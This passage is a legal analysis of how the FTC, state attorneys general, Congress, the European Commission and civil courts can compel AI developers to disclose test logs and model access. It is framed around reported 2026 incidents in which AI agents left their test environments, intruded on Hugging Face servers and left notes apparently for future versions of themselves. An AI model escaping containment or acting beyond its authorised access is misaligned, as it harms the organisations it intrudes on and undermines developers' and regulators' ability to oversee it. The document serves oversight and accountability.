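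If the two sides can't agree, the company can petition the Commission to limit or quash (cancel) the demand. It must file within 20 days of service or by the return date, whichever comes first, unless staff extend the deadline in writing. The petition must include every objection, and the company must still comply with any part of the demand it does not challenge. The Commission, which authorised the demand, also decides the petition and rarely grants one in full. Petitions normally become public, so a company with an embarrassing incident has a reason to settle the scope privately.

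If a company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order compliance. A judge can fine or otherwise punish the company for contempt only if it disobeys that order. Courts usually decide these cases quickly and from written filings, though an appeal can add months. If the company did not first petition the FTC to limit or quash the demand, the court may refuse to consider its objections.

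### Study orders under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to report on their business even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024, the FTC used it to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the investments that tie AI developers to cloud providers, and gave them 45 days to respond. The FTC said it wanted to understand the market, but noted that findings from such studies can inform later action.

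In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to companies that run chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI, Character.AI and Snap. Jacobs, in *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*, reports that the agency asked how the companies design chatbot personas, protect young users, make money from engagement and handle data from personal conversations. The orders also covered how the companies test for harm before and after release. OpenAI said it would cooperate fully, while Meta and Google declined to comment.

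The procedure for a 6(b) order resembles that for a civil investigative demand. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the FTC sent 6(b) orders on personalised pricing to nine companies in October 2026, gave them 45 days to respond, required a meeting with staff by day 14, and allowed them to petition to limit or quash the orders. The orders defined "document" to include material in AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. If the FTC used the same definition for an AI developer, it could ask for employees' conversations with the company's own models about a test.

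A company that ignores a 6(b) order owes a daily fine of several hundred dollars, starting 30 days after a notice of default. A fine that size is trivial for a frontier developer, so the real threat is again a court order. The FTC could use 6(b) orders to learn how often models escape their test environments across the industry, because every recipient answers the same questions. A civil investigative demand is better for establishing what one company knew about one escape, partly because it lets the FTC question the company's executives under oath.

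### What a court will enforce

The Supreme Court was once suspicious of broad agency demands. In 1924 it refused to make tobacco companies hand their correspondence to the FTC, and Justice Holmes objected to "fishing expeditions into private papers". Two later decisions gave agencies much more freedom to demand documents.

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper companies withheld wage records from a federal official, arguing that he first had to show that the wage law covered them. The Court ruled that he could investigate that question too. It also held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not require an agency to show probable cause before demanding a company's records. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had demanded reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an order about their prices. The Court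 held that an agency may make such a demand, even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

Courts also consider whether a demand is unduly burdensome, but the company has to prove that it is. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court said that companies should expect some burden and that judges should step in only when compliance threatens to seriously disrupt the business.

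The FTC could easily defend the purpose of a demand for every internal test log that a developer produced in one year. A developer that advertises its models as safe is making a claim to consumers, and the FTC has authority to check whether the claim is true.

Courts measure the relevance of test logs against the purpose stated in the agency's resolution. Logs from hacking tests, or from attempts to get round a model's safeguards, bear directly on claims about safety, unlike logs from a test of Finnish translation. But a resolution covering any product that uses AI makes it hard to argue that any log is irrelevant.

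The developer's best argument would be that compliance is too burdensome, because its logs could run to hundreds of millions of transcripts. Someone would have to check them for personal information and working attack code before handing them over. However, the companies' own reviews weaken this argument. Anthropic had already searched its transcripts with Claude's help, so it would have difficulty arguing in court that searching them was impossible.

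A judge would probably enforce a smaller request, such as one for a full list of the year's tests and complete logs from the hacking tests and any other run in which a model contacted an outside system. Investigators should also ask for a random sample of the remaining logs. Without one, they would depend on the developer's search to find everything important, and Anthropic's July search missed one of its incidents.

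Companies often narrow a demand by objecting to its dates, duplicates, the number of employees whose files they must search, or the cost of retrieving old data. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, can exempt particular documents but seldom the underlying logs. Companies rarely defeat a demand by arguing that they did nothing wrong, that the law doesn't cover them, or that another agency is asking for the same material. A trade secrecy claim usually doesn't keep documents from the agency, but it can affect how the agency must protect them.

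### The demands of 2026

The first large demand of the year mostly concerned OpenAI's effect on its users. On 12 June, five weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion became public, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reported that the subpoena covered advertising, the handling of health data, activities involving minors, and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

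On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so in a controlled way. They wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter was not a subpoena, although press reports often describe the coalition's action as an investigation. OpenAI could therefore decline the requests without breaking any law, but destroying the records after this warning would have been dangerous for it.

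Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed with a real subpoena on 20 August. Its text is public, which is unusual, and it shows how much an attorney general can ask for. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. They include:

- all documents about the July intrusion and the tests that led to it;
- all documents about any other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a computer system without authorisation;
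- any notes that a model left "apparently for future versions of itself";
- the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and all documents about those concerns;
- "all materials" relating to the unreleased model involved in the intrusion.

Read literally, the last request covers the model's weights and training data. OpenAI could fairly object that the state doesn't need them to investigate consumer deception, and that copying them onto the hard drives the subpoena calls for would be a security risk. Most of the requests also have no date limit. A judge would probably narrow the requests, but OpenAI would have a hard time withholding the documents about the July tests.

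The request for employees' names is more awkward. Investigators need witnesses, and employees who raised concerns are the obvious ones to call. But OpenAI would have to list its internal critics to answer the request, and employees who expect to be listed may not raise concerns in the future. The August letter did demand that OpenAI not punish protected whistleblowers.

Alabama's legal theory is that OpenAI's failure to control its models may have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. This theory is weak because the intrusion took place during an internal test, not in a sale to anyone in Alabama. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that none of the requests mentions Alabama consumers, and calls this the obvious ground for a challenge. Under the reasoning of *Oklahoma Press*, however, an agency may investigate whether its law applies before proving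 that it does, so the weakness would matter much more if Alabama sued.

OpenAI told reporters that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities. Two days after the subpoena's 14 September deadline, Katherine Robertson, Alabama's chief counsel, said on television that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). She did not announce any move to enforce the subpoena. Partial compliance while the two sides negotiate is common, so her statement doesn't show that OpenAI refused to comply.

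In early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the intrusion, and on 29 September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the subpoena concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, but does not reproduce the questions. Bonta argued, without naming a statute, that developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing.

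California Attorney General Rob Bonta has several legal grounds to choose from in investigating OpenAI. When the investigation opened, he said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also enforces SB 53, so he could check OpenAI's logs against its published safety framework. When his office cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. That agreement may be his strongest basis, since he would not have to argue that a general consumer law covers a laboratory test. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information about the incident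 to his office.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A senior official told Reuters the investigation was industry-wide. The agency also plans to question METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in to examine their incidents.

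On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about the incidents, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency was also seeking documents about safeguards.

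The FTC is looking for violations of consumer-protection law. The request for marketing materials suggests it could prove them by comparing what a company told customers about safety with what the company's own tests had found. The FTC could also treat careless testing as an unfair practice, but it would have to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. That would be harder because the known victims of the testing incidents were mostly organisations, not individual consumers.

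On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it didn't name. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The demand was reported the day Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In its filing, the company warned investors that the investigation could be costly and force it to redesign its models.

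OpenAI said it would work constructively with the FTC. If the agency served the demands on the day it sent them, petitions to quash were due by 3 November unless staff had extended the deadline. Infobae's 4 November report mentions no petition, and the FTC had not announced action against either company.

On 14 October eight states, six of which had signed the August letter, sued OpenAI or announced that they were doing so, but mainly over a different subject. Iowa's petition accuses the company of failing to give proper warnings about ChatGPT or to restrict its use by minors, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports similar claims by Texas, another signatory. Harm to children who use a product is much easier to fit into a consumer-protection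 statute than an intrusion during a test, so the subpoenas about testing may be more likely to produce information than to establish liability.

### Whether investigations punish honesty

A subpoena or a civil investigative demand does not establish that its recipient broke the law, but it is expensive to answer and can alarm customers and investors. A company might therefore conclude from the events of 2026 that it should publish less. Alabama based several of its requests on phrases in OpenAI's notice about the intrusion, and a shorter notice would have given the state less material for its requests.

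The objection is weak in OpenAI's case. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible, as the 15 attorneys general pointed out. Outside researchers also revealed the posts on the German wiki. OpenAI would have faced questions whatever it published, and harsher ones if it had kept silent.

Anthropic has a better complaint, because it found its first incidents by searching its own records and still received the same kind of demand as OpenAI. But exempting companies that disclose would let them choose which of their incidents the authorities may examine, and Anthropic's first explanation of its models' behavior turned out to be wrong. Authorities would do better to reward prompt disclosure when they decide on penalties, and to send equally searching demands to developers that have reported nothing. The FTC has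 said that other companies received demands for testimony, which is encouraging on that last point, though it hasn't named them.

### Congressional subpoenas

Congress can also subpoena companies, but it had mostly written letters about the testing incidents. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter on 9 September with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, and complained that the company had redacted important details, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Unlike a letter, a committee's subpoena is legally binding. The House Judiciary Committee's chair used one in November 2025 to demand information about OpenAI's dealings with foreign regulators, which Bloomberg Law covered in *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). A committee needs a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to write a new law, but doesn't have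 to suspect a violation. There is no formal procedure for petitioning against the subpoena, and the recipient generally can't sue to block it, because the Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work. Committees also don't consider themselves bound by legal privilege, and they can publish what they receive. Enforcement is slower and more political than for an agency. The full House or Senate usually has to vote to hold the recipient in contempt and refer the case to federal prosecutors, who may decline to prosecute. A conviction carries up to a year in prison.

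### False answers and destroyed records

The FTC requires someone at the company to certify under oath that it has produced everything requested, and written answers must also be under oath. Alabama's form requires the signer to swear that nobody has "concealed, withheld, mutilated, falsified" or otherwise altered any documents. Signers therefore have a personal reason to ask engineers whether the search was complete.

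Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, and can be an offence even if the investigation has not yet begun. Companies can also be prosecuted and fined up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the resulting gain or loss. That is little money for a frontier developer, so the risk to individuals is probably the stronger deterrent. State laws on perjury and obstruction cover false answers to state authorities.

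These offences require intent. A developer that gave the FTC a sincere but wrong explanation of its model's behaviour would not have committed a crime, though it would be wise to correct the explanation once it discovered the error. Alabama expressly requires OpenAI to supplement its answers with any new information it obtains.

Automatic deletion is a risk for AI companies, which may generate more logs than they want to store. Deleting old logs on a normal schedule is usually lawful until a company has reason to expect an investigation or a lawsuit. OpenAI had such a reason by 3 August at the latest, when the 15 attorneys general listed the records they wanted it to keep and warned of sanctions for losing them. If a company loses evidence after such a warning, a judge in a later lawsuit can fine it or, if the loss was deliberate, tell the jury to assume the missing records would have hurt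 its case.

Prosecutors have used obstruction laws against an executive who hid a security incident from the FTC. The agency was investigating a 2014 data breach at Uber, and had sent the company a civil investigative demand, when hackers stole data on 57 million riders and drivers in 2016. Joe Sullivan, Uber's head of security, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. The FTC did not learn of the second breach for about a year. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

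## The European Commission's powers to demand information and access to models

The European Commission can demand access to an AI model and records about it, and can itself fine a developer that refuses. An American agency usually has to ask a judge to enforce its demand for documents. The Commission's powers come from Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 of the AI Act. They took effect for providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, and the Commission exercises them mostly through its AI Office. In July 2026, it adopted Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets out the detailed procedure.

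Before August, the Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### The steps from dialogue to a fine

| Step | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
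|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | The AI Office chooses to hold one before it requests information, access or measures | The Act imposes no duty to take part |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs documents or answers to check compliance, or its scientific panel asks for them | Give complete and correct answers by the deadline |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is not enough to judge compliance, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Provide the access that the Commission specifies |
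| Required measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate | Comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or failure to comply with any of the three powers above | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office does not have to hold a structured dialogue at any stage. Since 2025 it has relied on less formal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

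Under Article 93, a structured dialogue can end a case if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with competition law, where companies can resolve an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

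A request under Article 91 can cover the technical documentation that providers must already keep, and any other information necessary to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, what information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for mistakes. The Act sets no minimum deadline. A provider can ask for more time, but it must do so before the deadline and give reasons.

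Complaints can also lead to a request. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and the office runs a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests, and more detailed ones, than signatories. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent non-signatory.

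Under the rules for sending documents, the Commission treats a file that contains malware as not received. This could hinder disclosure of hacking tests, since their logs may well include working attack code. The Commission must tell the sender and allow reasonable time to fix the problem. The regulation also provides for live feeds, and the Commission decides their method and duration. A feed of security alerts could be useful after an incident, though someone at the Commission would have to monitor it.

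Before an evaluation under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office doesn't have to suspect a breach if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may start an evaluation in response to a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises it.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only has to meet the general test of being necessary and appropriate. This is odd because a recall is the harsher measure, and a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for it.

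The implementing regulation allows the Commission to act sooner by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an infringement on a first examination and an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. None of the four articles mentions interim measures, whereas EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, expressly provide for them. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant it.

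The maximum fine for refusing information or access is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. Christoph puts the limit for such refusals at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum for them. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which in competition law increase with each day of refusal, but it sets no rate for them, so it is unclear whether the Commission could charge a provider for each day it refuses.

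Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent under court review doesn't count.

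Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission cannot question executives under oath or search a model provider's offices, as American authorities can. It has wider powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. For those systems, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. However, an inspection would have to concern the system, so it may not cover the records of a test on an unreleased model.

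### What access to a model can include

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation adds internal access, access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is in use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit requests to that level.

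Each kind of access would help evaluators answer different questions. Through an ordinary API, they see roughly what customers see, with the company's filters in place. With the weights, they could run the model without the filters, or retrain it to check for abilities it doesn't normally show. Access to the hosting infrastructure may show how well a test environment is sealed off from the internet, which matters for incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. If evaluators could change the system's state, they could stop an agent partway through a task, alter what it sees and let it continue. Anthropic's researchers used a similar method on Mythos 5 when they found that the company's first explanation of its incidents was wrong.

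The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights to check whether its provider has a copyright policy. It must demand access in a formal decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the connection. Otherwise a company could technically comply by providing a connection so slow that testing would take months. The regulation separately forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

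The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could record what its evaluators do. A provider that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them, or prepare its defence before the evaluators had finished. But logs also help a provider notice the theft of its weights or an agent leaving its test environment, and either could happen during an official evaluation. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. It would be sensible for the Commission to keep its own complete log whenever it uses this power, though the regulation does not oblige it to.

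It is not fully settled where the evaluators would run a model. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Moving a frontier model's weights to Brussels would create another place where they could be stolen. For some purposes, working on the developer's own machines would be safer, as long as the evaluators could trust what they saw there.

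### The independent experts

The AI Office may not have enough people to evaluate many models itself. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited by Christoph).

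The Commission can appoint outside experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts over at least the previous 12 months between the expert and any provider, including competitors of the company under evaluation. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

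The rule is reasonable, but it will be awkward to apply, because evaluators have mostly learned to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them. METR examined incidents for both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so it would have to explain its contacts with two of the companies most likely to be evaluated. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists as a member Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for both companies. Most of the panel's members work in academia, where such ties may be less common, but few academics have had the kind of access the regulation describes.

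Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security throughout the appointment. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection gives the Commission grounds to end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

### Who may read the Commission's file

Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the company can ask to see the file. The company receives every document the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. The complete file goes only to a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the company has hired and named in advance. They may not show the documents to their client, and the Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents only on its premises. If one of them takes a job with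 the company, or with another company in the same markets, within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be told promptly.

The rules on outside advisers matter because the file on one developer may contain another company's evidence. If the Commission investigated OpenAI, it might hold Anthropic's or Irregular's records of similar incidents. OpenAI's advisers could use those records to argue that escapes were common and hard to prevent, but OpenAI's engineers could not study them. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers, if disclosing it would harm its owner more than it would help the defence.

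The company can't see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. The company may use the documents it obtains only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. The regulation gives journalists and independent researchers no access. A business whose complaint started the case gets only a chance to comment before the Commission closes it.

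The Commission can require a company to mark the passages it considers confidential and, by a set deadline, to provide reasons for each document or passage, a redacted copy, and a short, non-confidential description of each redaction. If the company misses the deadline or provides only some of this material, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, even if the company marked it as such.

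A properly made claim can also fail if the Commission decides that the material is not a secret or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. The Commission must then notify the owner, who has one week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the material after at least one more week, which leaves little time to ask the EU courts to stop it. Anyone who gives documents to the Commission voluntarily is treated as having agreed that it may grant access to them under these rules, so a developer that volunteers documents to the AI Office should still mark its secrets.

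### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 within four weeks of gaining the power. On 26 August a spokesman said that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Accounts differ on the date of the requests because the Commission announced them in stages. Mondaq's guide says that the AI Office issued them on 29 August, the weekend of Virkkunen's post, but the spokesman had described them three days earlier.

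The Commission sent two sets of requests, which many news reports treated as one. The first, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, how they follow up the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. These companies also had to describe how they comply with EU copyright law, according to Mondaq's guide.

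The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In early September, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. On 9 October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also named OpenAI and Anthropic. The scientific panel held a special meeting that day on models escaping their developers' control. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, then reported that the Commission had opened an investigation into the two companies and asked them about their incidents. But the subjects it listed were the same as in August, namely security, external evaluation and monitoring.

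Virkkunen gave a clearer account in Lisbon in November, which ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the largest companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their replies. On Friday 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about incidents, asking how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She described a formal investigation as a possible next step, so the October reports that one had begun were premature.

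She said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She also said that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. This is strong evidence that incident reports are not enough by themselves, since the AI Office had received them and still had to ask how many incidents there were. A request for information can get a better count, but only of incidents the developer has found.

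### Does the Act apply to a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the Act doesn't cover the tests in which these incidents happened. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. According to the commentary in Huxiu, these definitions together create a structural loophole, because the models that escaped were in internal testing.

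A Commission official took the opposing view, telling reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico reported that this broad reading could lead to the first legal battles with the companies.

As the official said, the argument is hard to reconcile with the definitions. OpenAI failed to contain its model, but that does not amount to supplying it to anyone. The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did reach real servers, but OpenAI thought that it was running a contained test.

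The Commission has better arguments. Some of the Act's duties make sense only if they begin before release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Act's preamble says they should evaluate models with systemic risk "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". If a company later releases the model, the Commission can reasonably ask how it ran those evaluations and what went wrong. Any model that was on sale in the EU when it was tested is covered in any case. That could matter for the July intrusion, which involved a second OpenAI model as well as the unreleased one that Alabama asked about.

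A model that the company never releases is the hardest case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such a model may still fall under the Act. The preamble partly supports this, because it exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and only if people's rights are unaffected. A model that writes most of a company's commercial code might not qualify for this exemption. A prototype that staff use only for a hacking evaluation probably would, unless it affected people's rights, for example by breaking into their accounts.

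The dispute matters less for information requests than for the later steps. Article 91 covers any information necessary to assess a provider's compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because of the models they already sell. The record of a failed test on an unreleased model may show whether the company's security and risk assessments are adequate for its released models. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so a company could more plausibly refuse access to a prototype by arguing that it doesn't yet meet the definition.

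### What a company may refuse to provide

The Act does not say when a company may decline to answer because the answer would incriminate it. The law firm Orrick (2024) looked for lessons about the Commission's new powers in competition law, where the Commission gained most of its experience of investigating companies. The leading case on self-incrimination is *Orkem v Commission* (1989), about a French chemical company that the Commission suspected of taking part in a plastics cartel.

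The Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and produce existing documents, even if they help prove a case against it. But the Commission may not force the company to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, because proving the infringement is the Commission's job. The Court therefore allowed questions about who had attended the producers' meetings. It annulled others, including one about the aim of measures to support higher prices, because answering would have meant admitting to a price-fixing agreement.

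*Orkem* is based on general rights of defence in EU law, so it very likely applies to the AI Act, which also lets the Commission impose large fines. If so, OpenAI would have to state how many times its models reached the internet without permission, and hand over the logs. It could refuse to answer whether it had negligently failed to assess a systemic risk. A question about why staff let a test continue after a warning would be harder to classify. The company would have to produce messages that staff wrote at the time, but it might be able to decline to write a new explanation.

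Companies can also withhold some legal advice, but EU law protects less of it than American law does. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court confirmed that in Commission competition investigations the protection covers only advice from independent lawyers, not from a company's own legal staff. Under its earlier case law, the lawyer must also be qualified to practise in a member state. The Commission may therefore be able to demand an American developer's internal legal memo about an incident, or advice from a firm with only American lawyers.

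A provider that considers a request too broad can rely on *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). During an investigation into a suspected cement cartel, the Commission sent the company an extremely long questionnaire about its transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The Court annulled the request because the Commission had described the suspected infringement so vaguely that the company could not judge whether the information was necessary. The Court also considered that the Commission could have been more precise, since it had already been investigating for more than two years.

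The August requests came at the start of the Commission's inquiries, when the Court would probably accept a more general explanation. A later demand for every test transcript "to assess compliance with the AI Act" would be vulnerable to challenge. Article 78 of the Act would also help the company, because it requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data. The November questions, as Virkkunen described them, look much safer because they concern a particular kind of incident at two companies that had reported such incidents.

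A wide search can be lawful. In 2023 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected Meta's challenge to a Commission request, made in a competition investigation, for internal documents that matched long lists of search terms. By then the Commission had agreed to a special procedure for documents containing sensitive personal information. It could propose a similar arrangement for test transcripts, using search terms to find unauthorised connections and a separate procedure for private data and attack code.

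A company can probably challenge a binding request directly in the EU courts if it files within two months, or refuse to comply and contest the fine. Suing does not suspend the duty to answer unless a judge orders it, and a case can take years. HeidelbergCement won its case five years after receiving the Commission's questionnaire, by which time the Commission had already closed the cement investigation for lack of evidence. A developer that wants a narrower request will usually do better to negotiate with the AI Office before the deadline.

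## Lawsuits: court-ordered disclosure and legal privilege

Anyone with a plausible legal claim can sue a developer, and in an American lawsuit the plaintiff's lawyers can then demand evidence from the developer in a stage called discovery. Discovery can reach records that no regulator has requested, because the plaintiff chooses the questions and has a strong interest in finding damaging answers. A regulator can ask only about matters within its authority and has to pick a few targets from many.

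### How discovery works

The plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first, in which the defendant argues that the complaint would not show a legal wrong even if every fact in it were true. Many judges hold back most discovery until they have decided this motion. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then lets each side obtain any unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help resolve the dispute, and whether the cost of producing it outweighs the benefit. Several of these factors favour a family suing a frontier developer over a death, since the company is rich and holds most of the evidence. State courts have broadly similar rules.

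A company's defence can widen what it has to disclose. If a developer argues that it tested a chatbot carefully before release, the plaintiff can ask for the tests.

Lawyers normally start with requests for documents, which the other side has 30 days to answer. They can also send written questions and hold depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before trial. A plaintiff can require the company to testify on a list of topics. The company chooses the witness but must prepare that person to testify to everything the company can reasonably be expected to know, so it can't avoid questions about a test by sending someone who wasn't there. Lawyers can also use subpoenas to get documents and testimony from outsiders, such as a firm that ran an evaluation or a company whose servers an AI agent entered.

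If a company refuses a request and the lawyers can't settle the matter themselves, the plaintiff can file a motion to compel. A company that disobeys the resulting order risks sanctions. The judge can make it pay the other side's costs, bar it from using certain evidence, treat a disputed fact as proved or, in extreme cases, decide the whole case against it.

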